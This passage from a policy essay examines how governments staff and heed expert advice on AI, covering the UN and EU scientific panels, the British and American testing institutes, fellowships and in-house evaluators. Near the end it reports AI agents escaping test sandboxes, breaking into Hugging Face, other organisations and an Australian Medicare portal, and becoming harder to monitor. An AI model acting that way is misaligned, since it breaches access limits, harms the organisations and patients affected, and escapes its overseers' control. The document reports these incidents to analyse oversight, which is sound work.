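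When the AI Office requests a task, the EU also pays a fee to the lead author (called the rapporteur) and the two contributors. Other members get only their expenses. The regulation provides no fee for work that members start themselves, including a warning about a dangerous model. Members therefore have a financial reason to work on the AI Office's questions before their own, though they may not care much about the money.

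### A chair with government advisers

The International AI Safety Report separates the people governments choose from the people who write it. Britain launched the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and asked Bengio to chair it. He leads a team of writers, and an advisory panel comments on the drafts. More than 30 countries and international organisations have each nominated someone to the panel.

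A government can therefore have an expert it trusts read the text before publication, but it can't block a finding or remove a writer. A nominee who thinks a draft exaggerates a danger can argue the point, and the chair and writers then decide. This arrangement avoids the year of negotiation that the UN panel needed, but it makes the report depend heavily on the chair, whom a single government appointed. Readers who doubt Bengio's judgement have less reason to trust the report than if governments had elected the chair, even if the advisers caught every mistake.

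### The US president's council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, from which President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks, is an example of political appointment. Trump named its first 13 members on 25 March 2026, and his advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios co-chair it. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. Twelve of the 13 are executives and one, the physicist John Martinis, is an academic researcher, according to Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the White House's list.

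Scientific American reports that President Biden's council had 28 members, 19 of them academic researchers, and that every council since 2001 except Trump's has had at least ten academic researchers. An expert told the magazine that the membership has always reflected the president's priorities.

Some of the new members have technical backgrounds. Martinis has a Nobel Prize, and Brin, Huang and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, all belong to the National Academy of Engineering. They know a great deal about chips, computing and running large companies. But none of the new members is an academic who studies AI, and most of the members' companies or investments stand to gain from AI's growth.

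The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs most outside bodies that advise the American government, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee has to perform. Trump's order creating his science and technology advisory council also requires "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", as AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) notes.

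The White House said that the council would focus on what emerging technologies mean for the American workforce. One would expect a balanced council on that subject to include a labour economist or someone from a trade union, but the first 13 members include neither. A defender could reply that balance applies to the finished council, which can have up to 24 members according to Fortune (2026), so Trump still has room to add both. American judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce such a vague standard, and the president can choose members without anyone's consent. So the balance rule does little to limit a president who wants advice from people who already agree with him or her.

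### Does representation cost expertise?

The argument against national quotas is that a panel has few seats and the people who know most about AI are concentrated in a few countries. If a rule reserves seats for other countries, weaker candidates will fill some of them and the panel's advice will be less accurate. On this argument, a government that wants accurate advice should choose the best people, wherever they come from.

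The UN panel has to assess AI's effects on societies around the world, a much wider subject than how to build frontier models. Expertise in building those models is concentrated in a few mostly American and Chinese companies, but a Ugandan researcher may well know more than anyone in California about how AI is changing schools in Uganda.

Nationality is also a poor measure of where somebody's knowledge comes from. The two Americans on the UN panel are Vipin Kumar, a professor at Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor at Colorado. The four members from big American technology firms must therefore have other nationalities, so the limit of two Americans hasn't kept out people with inside knowledge of American companies.

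It is harder to tell whether a quota changes a panel's membership. On the EU's list, sixteen countries have exactly one member, so at most 16 of the 60 members could owe their seats to the rule that guarantees each country a seat. The true number is probably lower, because some would have won a seat anyway. For example, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the only Irish member, and the panel's members nominated him as chair. The limit of three per country may have excluded strong candidates from the seven countries that reached it, but the Commission doesn't say how many.

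Choosing one panel member from each group may slightly lower the panel's average expertise, even when thousands of people apply. Consider a rough model with invented scores, in which 2,600 applicants come from 40 groups of equal size and expertise follows the same bell curve in each group. The best 40 applicants would average 2.51 standard deviations above the typical applicant, while the best person from each group would average 2.35, a difference of 0.16. With only 80 applicants, two per group, the quota would lower the average by 0.23, from 0.79 to 0.56, which is a much larger share of the benefit of being selective.

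Now suppose applicants from four of the groups score one standard deviation higher on average, perhaps because the leading laboratories are in their countries. Without a quota, these four groups would win about 21 of the 40 seats.

| Loss in average score from the quota | 2,600 applicants | 26,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise spread evenly | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Four stronger groups | 0.34 | 0.39 |

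Having more applicants reduces the expertise lost to a quota if expertise is spread evenly across groups, but not if it is concentrated in a few, because the best people in a larger pool come even more often from the strong groups. The UN's 2,600 applications therefore don't prove that its limits on nationality didn't reduce the panel's expertise. But the losses in the model are small. Even with four stronger groups, the panel chosen under the quota averages 2.45 standard deviations above a typical applicant from the other 36 groups, compared with 2.79 without it. Reviewers who rank people from a form and a short CV could easily make mistakes larger than this difference. The model's quota is also stricter than the UN's rule, which allows two members per country and doesn't guarantee any country a seat.

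Averaging experts' judgments doesn't remove the errors they share, so a slightly weaker expert with a different background can make a panel of similar people more accurate. Geographic quotas may bring in different backgrounds, but they don't guarantee it. On the EU panel, for example, Charlotte Stix counts as Austrian and Marius Hobbhahn as German, but Stix has worked at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn co-founded. The EU regulation has no equivalent of the UN's limit of two members per employer.

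Defenders of representation usually argue that governments ignore panels they don't trust, however accurate those panels are. The UN created its panel mainly to inform talks between governments, and it would fail at that if no government trusted it, though companies, journalists and other researchers could still use its reports.

It is less clear that representation produces trust. The Group of 77 and China could not support the draft resolution in June 2025, but they welcomed the list of members the following February and, in the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), acknowledged the effort to achieve "broad geographical representation". The text of the resolution had changed in between, so the choice of members may not fully explain the shift. The United States voted against the panel even though it had as many members as the rules allow. Ukraine did not vote for the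 panel because a Russian expert was given a seat.

The panel may also turn out to be less influential than the vote of 117 to two makes it look. One of the two opponents, the United States, is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and has more direct power over frontier AI companies than most of the 117 supporters combined. Its trust may matter more than that of many friendly governments if the aim is to influence how those companies behave, though the support of the 117 matters more for helping countries with few AI specialists of their own.

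A government can also set up a separate body for representatives. Alongside its 60 experts, the EU has an Advisory Forum of 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Companies and campaign groups can make their case there without taking seats from the experts, though the EU still applies its nationality rules to the expert panel. The UN's first draft proposed a similar division, with 20 experts and 40 elected advisers, but negotiators dropped it in less than two months.

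## Experts employed by the state

Most members of expert panels have jobs at universities or companies and serve part-time, reading evidence, commenting on drafts and sometimes voting. Specialists employed by the government might instead spend a week trying to make an unreleased model carry out a cyberattack, write up the results for ministers and then help to draft a rule to address the danger. Government specialists are also in the building when officials draw up the options, can often see confidential material, and can answer a follow-up question the same afternoon.

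Experts employed by the state give up some freedom to speak publicly. A panel member can tell a newspaper that they think the government is making a mistake, but an employee who did so might lose their job. A minister can also order a whole institute to stop publishing.

### Knowing enough to choose

A government that plans to rely on outside experts still needs some of its own to choose them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30% of the applicants for a panel are strong. An official without technical training approves 60% of the strong applicants and 50% of the weak ones, because their CVs look much the same. Only 34% of the people this official approves are strong, barely more than the 30% expected from random selection. If a specialist instead approves 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones, 63% of those approved are strong.

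In-house staff can also put precise questions to outside experts and notice when an answer goes beyond the expert's field. Reuel and colleagues argue that such staff can deter violations, since companies are more likely to obey the rules if they expect the regulator to catch them.

A government needs someone who can recognise a good specialist before it can hire its first one. Britain and the United States partly got round this problem by recruiting people whom leading AI companies had already hired. This is a sensible shortcut, but it lets the companies' idea of a good researcher shape the state's.

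A single institute may not be enough, because a team of model testers in another department is little help to a transport official who has to decide whether a self-driving car's own system can legally count as its driver. The US Department of Transportation had already agreed that it could when Brundage and Bryson (2016) argued, in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, that governments already had an AI policy, scattered across agencies that mostly didn't think of it as one. They thought these agencies needed to become more competent.

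### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. He announced the institute that November.

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but has a special structure meant to let it "operate like a startup". It has more than 100 technical staff. Its leaders have included a former head of OpenAI's governance team, researchers who had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

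ABC News reported that its budget is about eight times the $10 million a year its American counterpart gets, which would make it around $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its pay is still far below the AI industry's.

### The American centre

The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the 2025 renaming as a continuation of the institute's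 core mission. The department said the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research.

Estimates of the centre's budget vary. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives the $10 million that Congress allocated. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives $11 million, with a plan to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. Even $28 million would be about a third of what Britain spends. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has agreed that it could use more money.

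The centre's place in the chain of command is harder to establish than its budget. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does the job as well. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a desire to have the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made.

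The public may not be able to tell whether the move helps. In June 2026, three weeks after the president's executive order on testing frontier models, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test results (*CAISI Letter*). By November the centre had stopped publishing them. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for such tests in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

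### The EU AI Office and its scientific adviser

In spring 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Anthropic had just revealed Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

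The office sits inside the Commission's digital department. Fewer than a third of its staff work on safety. The office also promotes innovation, robotics and socially useful AI, and coordinates policy.

The Commission's strict hiring rules may have been behind an early dispute over the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, who was to have a strong influence on the office's hiring and work. The Commission appeared to want someone already on its staff. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that this would be a mistake. They thought it very unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a highly qualified AI scientist, since such a person could earn six or seven figures at a leading company. They also expected a weak appointment to put off other good applicants. They noted that within three months Britain's institute had hired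 people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier companies, and that the American one had recruited Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. More than 100 days after it was set up, the AI Office had neither a lead scientific adviser nor a head of AI safety.

The office lacked scientists and was already full of people who understood the Commission. An experienced official could have taught an outsider the procedures more easily than an outsider could have taught an official machine learning. Insiders do have advantages. A scientist who doesn't know how the Commission works may produce excellent findings that never get past the lawyers, and a career official is unlikely to own shares in an AI company. Fifty years of combined experience is also less impressive than it sounds, because ten people with five years each would supply it.

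Petropoulos and Reddel suggested that if the rules did exclude external candidates, the office should only regulate AI and leave its promotion to a new research body. That doesn't quite follow from their argument, because judging whether a model poses a systemic risk is regulation, and they say it is the job that most needs world-class scientists.

### Access by goodwill and access by law

The British government has no legal right to obtain AI models for testing. In April 2026 its AI Security Institute published detailed tests of Mythos's hacking abilities within six days. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. But Jimmy Farrell, a policy specialist cited in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, points out that such testing depends on AI companies' goodwill. Later that year the Financial Times reported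 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Relying on companies' goodwill may also affect what testers are willing to write. An institute that embarrasses a company in public might wait longer for access to its next model. This risk doesn't always stop the institute from publishing unflattering results, as it did for Mythos, though Anthropic was itself warning people about the model at the time.

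The EU has the opposite problem. Since August 2026 it has been able to compel developers to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models, but its safety unit is less than half the size of the British technical staff. Farrell recommends combining British technical expertise with European legal power. This seems right, because a government needs both access to a model and staff who can test it properly. The legal right looks easier to acquire, since a parliament can pass a law in a year and a good testing team takes longer to build.

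### Experts for legislators

Another reason legislators need their own experts is that much of their work is checking the executive. Müller had to ask the Commission itself whether it was competent. When the European Parliament's internal market committee arranged a hearing on Mythos, the draft agenda listed Anthropic's head of public policy, the head of the AI Office, someone from the EU's cybersecurity agency and Virkkunen. All four had an interest in how the members saw the matter.

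The US Congress used to have its own large body of experts, the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from both chambers. The staff wrote long studies with outside advisers, and generally set out options without recommending one. Critics complained that the studies often arrived after the debate had moved on, and some Republicans thought the office leaned left. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped paying for it. By then it had around 140 permanent staff and cost over $20 million a year, about twice what Congress now allocates to the centre that tests frontier AI.

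Nothing replaced it completely. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the National Academies carry out studies on request. The nearest successor is a science and technology team that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up in 2019. The team writes technology assessments, but the office's main job is to check how agencies spend money.

European parliaments built smaller offices, several of them partly inspired by the American one, and these have outlived it.

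| Parliament | Since | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1983 | Members of both chambers, who write the reports themselves |
| European Parliament | 1987 | Outside researchers, for a panel of members |
| United Kingdom | 1989 | A small staff and visiting doctoral students, who write short briefings |
| Germany | 1990 | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract |

Under the French arrangement, some legislators will almost certainly understand a report because they wrote it, but writing it takes up a lot of their time. The German arrangement produces deeper research, but members rarely meet the researchers. None of these offices tests frontier models, so they depend on the same published evidence as everyone else.

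### Fellows and who pays them

Fellowships are a cheaper way to bring specialists into government. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Reuel and colleagues recommend both to AI researchers, along with sabbaticals and part-time advisory roles, though they warn that such extra duties can slow progress towards a permanent academic post. Fellows usually stay for a year or two, which is long enough to help with a bill but often too short to see how the resulting law works in practice.

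Congressional offices have small budgets, so fellows paid by someone else are very attractive. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was funded largely by Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and to licensing rules that would suit the leading AI companies, with which the foundation had ties. That December it reported that AI companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, were helping to fund another set of fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

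Defenders of such programmes reply that funders don't direct the fellows' work and that each office decides whom to accept. This answers the charge that funders buy influence outright. But a funder doesn't need to give instructions if the programme tends to select people who already share the funder's concerns, and a congressional office can choose only from the candidates it is offered. Critics, for their part, overlook that without the fellows most of these offices would have had no expert in the role and would have relied more on lobbyists. Congress could settle much of the dispute by paying for the fellows itself.

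### Evaluators inside AI companies

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would place outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

The best argument for it may come from the AI Security Institute. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, warned the prime minister later that month that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. A tester who receives a finished model shortly before release would be among the last to find out. Someone working inside the company could see how much of the research AI was doing and which internal models staff were already using.

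Other industries have similar arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it reassigns them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. That risk would be at least as great in an AI company, where an evaluator might hope to be hired at several times their government salary.

The evaluators' usefulness would depend largely on who employs them. If the company pays them and can edit their reports, they would add little to its own safety team. If they work for the state and can report to it without the company's permission, they would give a government knowledge it now gets only from insiders with a stake in the company. They would also be hard to find. Placing ten evaluators at each of five companies would take 50 people, about as many as the AI Office has in its whole safety unit.

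David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A rich company can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can. Limiting the requirement to the few companies that train frontier models would answer most of that objection, although those companies would still help design the rules.

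### A shared background and a change of government

People who move between AI companies and government institutes bring knowledge that the state can't easily get elsewhere. They may also be loyal to old colleagues or hope to rejoin them. Long cooling-off periods would reduce the risk from those who hope to return, but would also make it harder to fill jobs that already pay badly. Keeping new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year or two would do less harm to recruitment.

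Shared assumptions are harder to deal with. The British institute began with advice from three AI companies, and several of its leaders came from two of them. People with that background may notice the dangers of very capable models sooner than the harm a mediocre one could do to benefit claimants. The staff also include people from universities, non-profit organisations and the security services, who presumably hold a range of views. In 2025 the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and adopted what it calls a "more focused remit". That is defensible for a team of this size, as long as ministers don't treat the institute as their source of advice on everything to do with AI.

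An in-house institute is also more exposed to politics than an outside panel. The American centre changed its name and purpose after a change of president, then lost two directors and stopped speaking publicly within a few months. By contrast, the British institute, founded by a Conservative prime minister, has survived under two Labour ones and received more funding.

Obernolte's bill would give the American centre a basis in law, which would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish. Congress could also add a duty to publish results. But the bill would not protect the centre's budget. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding, without repealing the law that established it.

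### Whether in-house experts have changed a decision

The clearest sign of influence came on November 30th 2026, when Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, quoted the institute's letter to a committee of MPs. He called for an international agreement on human control of AI, and hopes to secure one when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and that the institute published the letter at his request.

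The letter is dated the day before, so it is unlikely to have prompted plans on that scale. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the previous week. The institute may have been making the same case in private for months, or Burnham may have wanted an authoritative text to support a decision he had already made, and the public evidence is consistent with both.

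A smaller episode from April is in some ways more informative, because the institute had contributed new measurements of its own. On 15 April two ministers warned British businesses in an open letter that AI models were learning to do hacking work that used to require rare skills (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). The institute had just found Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) cites that finding beside the ministers' letter. But an open letter commits a government to very little, and the ministers might well have written anyway, since Anthropic had already declined to release Mythos generally because of its hacking abilities.

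Neither case shows a government doing something it would not otherwise have done. The published accounts of these episodes do not describe ministers dropping a plan after seeing test results, or a company delaying a release because government testers objected, either of which would be better evidence of influence. Their silence is weak evidence against the institute, since advice that changes a minister's mind in private rarely becomes public. The American centre is harder still to judge while it does not publish its findings, and the AI Office has had its full powers only since August.

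## Giving experts a route to decision-makers

Outsiders can rarely prove that advice changed a minister's mind. They can more easily find out whether the minister heard it, as long as they don't confuse hearing experts with consulting, citing or obeying them. A government consults experts when it asks for their views, even if nobody with power reads the replies. It cites them when it mentions their work in public, which it can do after deciding. It obeys them when it does what they recommend, though it might have done so anyway.

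A useful test of whether a government has heard an expert is that the advice reached someone with the power to act on it, while the decision was still open, and that this person had to answer it. A minister who reads a warning and explains why they reject it has heard the adviser better than one who praises the adviser in a speech but never reads the report.

The third part is the most debatable, because a prime minister who listens closely to a trusted adviser surely hears that adviser, even if no rule requires a reply. But without a rule, whether advisers are heard depends on who holds office and how busy they are, and outsiders can't tell whether leaders are paying attention or just being polite. A reply with reasons is some evidence that somebody read the advice, but it isn't proof, because officials are good at drafting replies that don't engage with it.

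The AI Security Institute's November letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, passes the first part of the test because he quoted it to MPs. It may have come too late to pass the second, and he had no obligation to answer it. The UN's scientific panel does worse. Its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. At the June session, according to UN Transcripts, a country speaking for itself had three minutes before the microphone cut off. The delegates can report back to their governments, but they don't regulate AI companies, and no government has to respond to the panel's findings.

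### Four mechanisms

Experts who may only answer questions cannot warn about a danger that nobody has asked about. Some advisory bodies are therefore allowed to raise issues without being asked. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, can start work on its own initiative as well as on request, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The risk is that experts spend months on a subject that no official has to make a decision about.

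Officials find a warning harder to ignore when they must reply with reasons. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order anyone to change anything. When it sends a safety recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the secretary has 90 days to answer in writing and must give reasons for refusing any part of it. The secretary can still refuse, but if a similar crash follows, anyone can look up the refusal. Writing these replies takes officials' time, so the duty suits a few serious warnings better than every comment an expert makes.

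Direct access to the head of government is the fastest route, and it bypasses departments that might soften the message. It also bypasses people who might have caught a mistake and who will have to carry out the decision. Such access usually belongs to a particular adviser under a particular leader, so it can disappear after an election.

Publishing advice puts pressure on recipients who would prefer to forget it, because legislators and journalists can ask about it, but it can't force them to act on it. Experts also can't publish everything they know, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone else do the same. If a government publishes all the advice it receives, its advisers may become more cautious in writing and give their real opinions only in private conversation.

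These mechanisms are more useful together than separately. Experts gain little from a right to raise matters if the recipient can ignore their warnings, or from a duty to reply if they may speak only when asked.

### The EU panel's powers

The EU's scientific panel has parts of all of these except direct access to a head of government. Its strongest power is to issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The alert must set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model, ask the company to take particular measures, or designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. The Commission can also fine companies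 up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

Any member can begin preparing an alert without permission, but issuing it takes a simple majority of the whole panel, or 31 of the 60 members. Absent members therefore count against it by default, but the European Commission's regulation lets the panel's rules include a silence procedure, in which anyone who doesn't object counts as agreeing. Suppose 25 members favour an alert, 10 oppose it and 25 never respond. In an ordinary vote the alert falls six short, but under a silence procedure it passes with 50. For a panel of busy, part-time members, whether to use a silence procedure could matter more than the size of the majority required.

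The panel's other main power is to ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. This takes fewer votes, since a third of the members (20) is enough.

| | Qualified alert | Information request |
|---|---|---|
| Members who must agree | 31 | 20 |
| Who submits it | The panel | The rapporteur for a task |
| AI Office's time limit | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |
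| If the AI Office declines | It closes the alert | It must give the panel its reasons |
| When member states hear of it | Before the office takes measures | In regular reports on requests and decisions |

The two-week limit is less strict than it looks, because the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives. The regulation doesn't limit how often the office may do this. Even an office acting in good faith needs some such power, since a vague alert might be impossible to assess in two weeks, but the office could also use it to delay a decision.

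The AI Office must state its reasons if it refuses an information request or turns down a national regulator's request for the panel's help. Oddly, the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closes a qualified alert, even though more than half the panel supported the alert and it may concern a dangerous model. The alert therefore passes the first part of the test for being heard and probably the second, but only half of the third, because the office has to make a decision but doesn't have to explain it.

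A written explanation might reveal trade secrets or damage a company that the office has just cleared, but the office could address both risks by sending its reasons to the panel in confidence. It will probably explain itself informally anyway, because it helps run the panel's secretariat and meets the members regularly. Still, a duty to explain matters most when relations are bad, and the Commission could create one by copying a phrase it has already used twice in the same regulation.

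Only a rapporteur can submit an information request, and the Commission appoints the rapporteurs, so members who begin an alert on their own initiative may be unable to seek documents until the Commission appoints one of them as rapporteur. If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, can read the documents. Up to three people might then have to persuade at least 28 colleagues to vote for an alert based on evidence those colleagues can't see. This protects companies' secrets, but it leaves panel members deferring to one another much as ministers defer to them.

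The panel can rely only partly on publication. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. The regulation's list of documents to publish doesn't mention alerts by name, and members may not disclose confidential information they learn through their work. If the office closed an alert that relied on a company's documents, the members who raised it could safely tell a journalist very little.

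### The panel's first case

The panel had an early chance to be useful in the summer of 2026. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer.

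On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act. According to the European Commission, they discussed models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Five days later, news broke that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

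In November the Commission made a second round of requests, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 25 November it announced that the panel had contributed questions to its requests since the special meeting. The panel probably contributed mostly to the second round, because the questions the Commission described closely match that round, whereas Virkkunen had said in October that the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

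This is better evidence that officials heard the experts than most advisory bodies can offer. The panel met the responsible commissioner, and its questions reached an office with legal power to demand answers. They came about three months after the incidents but before the main decision, which is whether to open formal cases against the two companies. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could open them in December, though the decision may slip into January.

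The panel's influence is less clear. The Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel or whether it rejected any. The question about monitoring matches a topic from the October meeting, but the AI Office may have put that topic on the agenda because it already planned to ask about it. The requests were also the AI Office's own, and the Commission's announcement mentions no qualified alert. So the panel's first case shows that cooperation works when the office wants help, but not what would happen if the panel wanted to investigate a company and the office didn't.

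The route's usefulness also depends on the legal powers of the office that receives the panel's questions. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If it doesn't, the office can't compel the companies to answer.

In the meantime, the panel has been building other routes. Its chair and vice-chair met the Advisory Forum on 16 November and the AI Board, where member states are represented, two days later. On 23 November the full panel met in person for the first time, and the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work. These suggestions are "for discussion with the AI Office", so members can propose topics but don't fully control the agenda.

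### Whether officials use the evidence they get

Giving experts a route to decision-makers is only worthwhile if decision-makers sometimes act on what experts tell them. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs in response. They valued larger studies more, which is encouraging because few of them were researchers.

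The other experiment measured what municipalities did. The researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and later checked which municipalities had sent them. Learning about the evidence raised the chance that a municipality sent the letters by 10 percentage points. That is a large effect for a short conversation, but about nine in ten of the municipalities either would have sent the letters anyway or still didn't.

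Because the researchers chose the mayors at random, the information almost certainly caused the difference. But the mayors had the power to act on it, and the policy was cheap, simple and likely to raise money. Delaying a frontier model, by contrast, is expensive, contested and against the wishes of a rich company, so the Brazilian result is probably closer to a best case than to what an expert who advises a minister to do so should expect.

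*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines a harder step, getting governments to act on evidence they already have. It follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. The trials tested small changes to how the cities communicated with residents, such as rewording a letter. Although the cities had helped to produce this evidence about their own residents, they adopted the changes in only 27% of cases.

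The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes the cities adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a letter or message the city already sent. Cities adopted 67% of those changes, compared with 12% of new communications. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. An improved version of an existing letter goes out with the next batch, but somebody has to find a budget for a new letter and keep sending it.

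Unlike the Brazilian experiment, this comparison was not randomised. The trials within each city were randomised, but cities were not randomly assigned to alter old letters or create new ones, and the two kinds of project may have differed in other ways. Seventy-three trials is also a small number for such a comparison. Neither study involved AI or national ministers, or tested a formal duty to reply.

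The American finding suggests attaching advice to something officials already plan to do. The EU panel did this in the autumn when it added questions to letters the AI Office was already sending. A new monitoring scheme would need staff, money and someone to run it, so on this evidence a recommendation to set one up would be much more likely to lapse, even if the case for it were stronger.

### When the experts work for the company

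Some of the most important technical knowledge about an AI system exists only inside the company that built it. If a model does something dangerous in a private test, no panel can raise it until an employee or the company tells someone, as Australia learned in September 2026.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get into one health agency's non-public data, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

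On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and offered a briefing. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox, and spent several days confirming the fault. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

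| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from the second day, Services Australia |

In the table, 12 August is the day OpenAI found out, but OpenAI staff may have known slightly earlier. Based on these dates, OpenAI's silence took up about a third of the 92 days, and the government's internal delay about a tenth. The longest period was before anyone noticed the breach.

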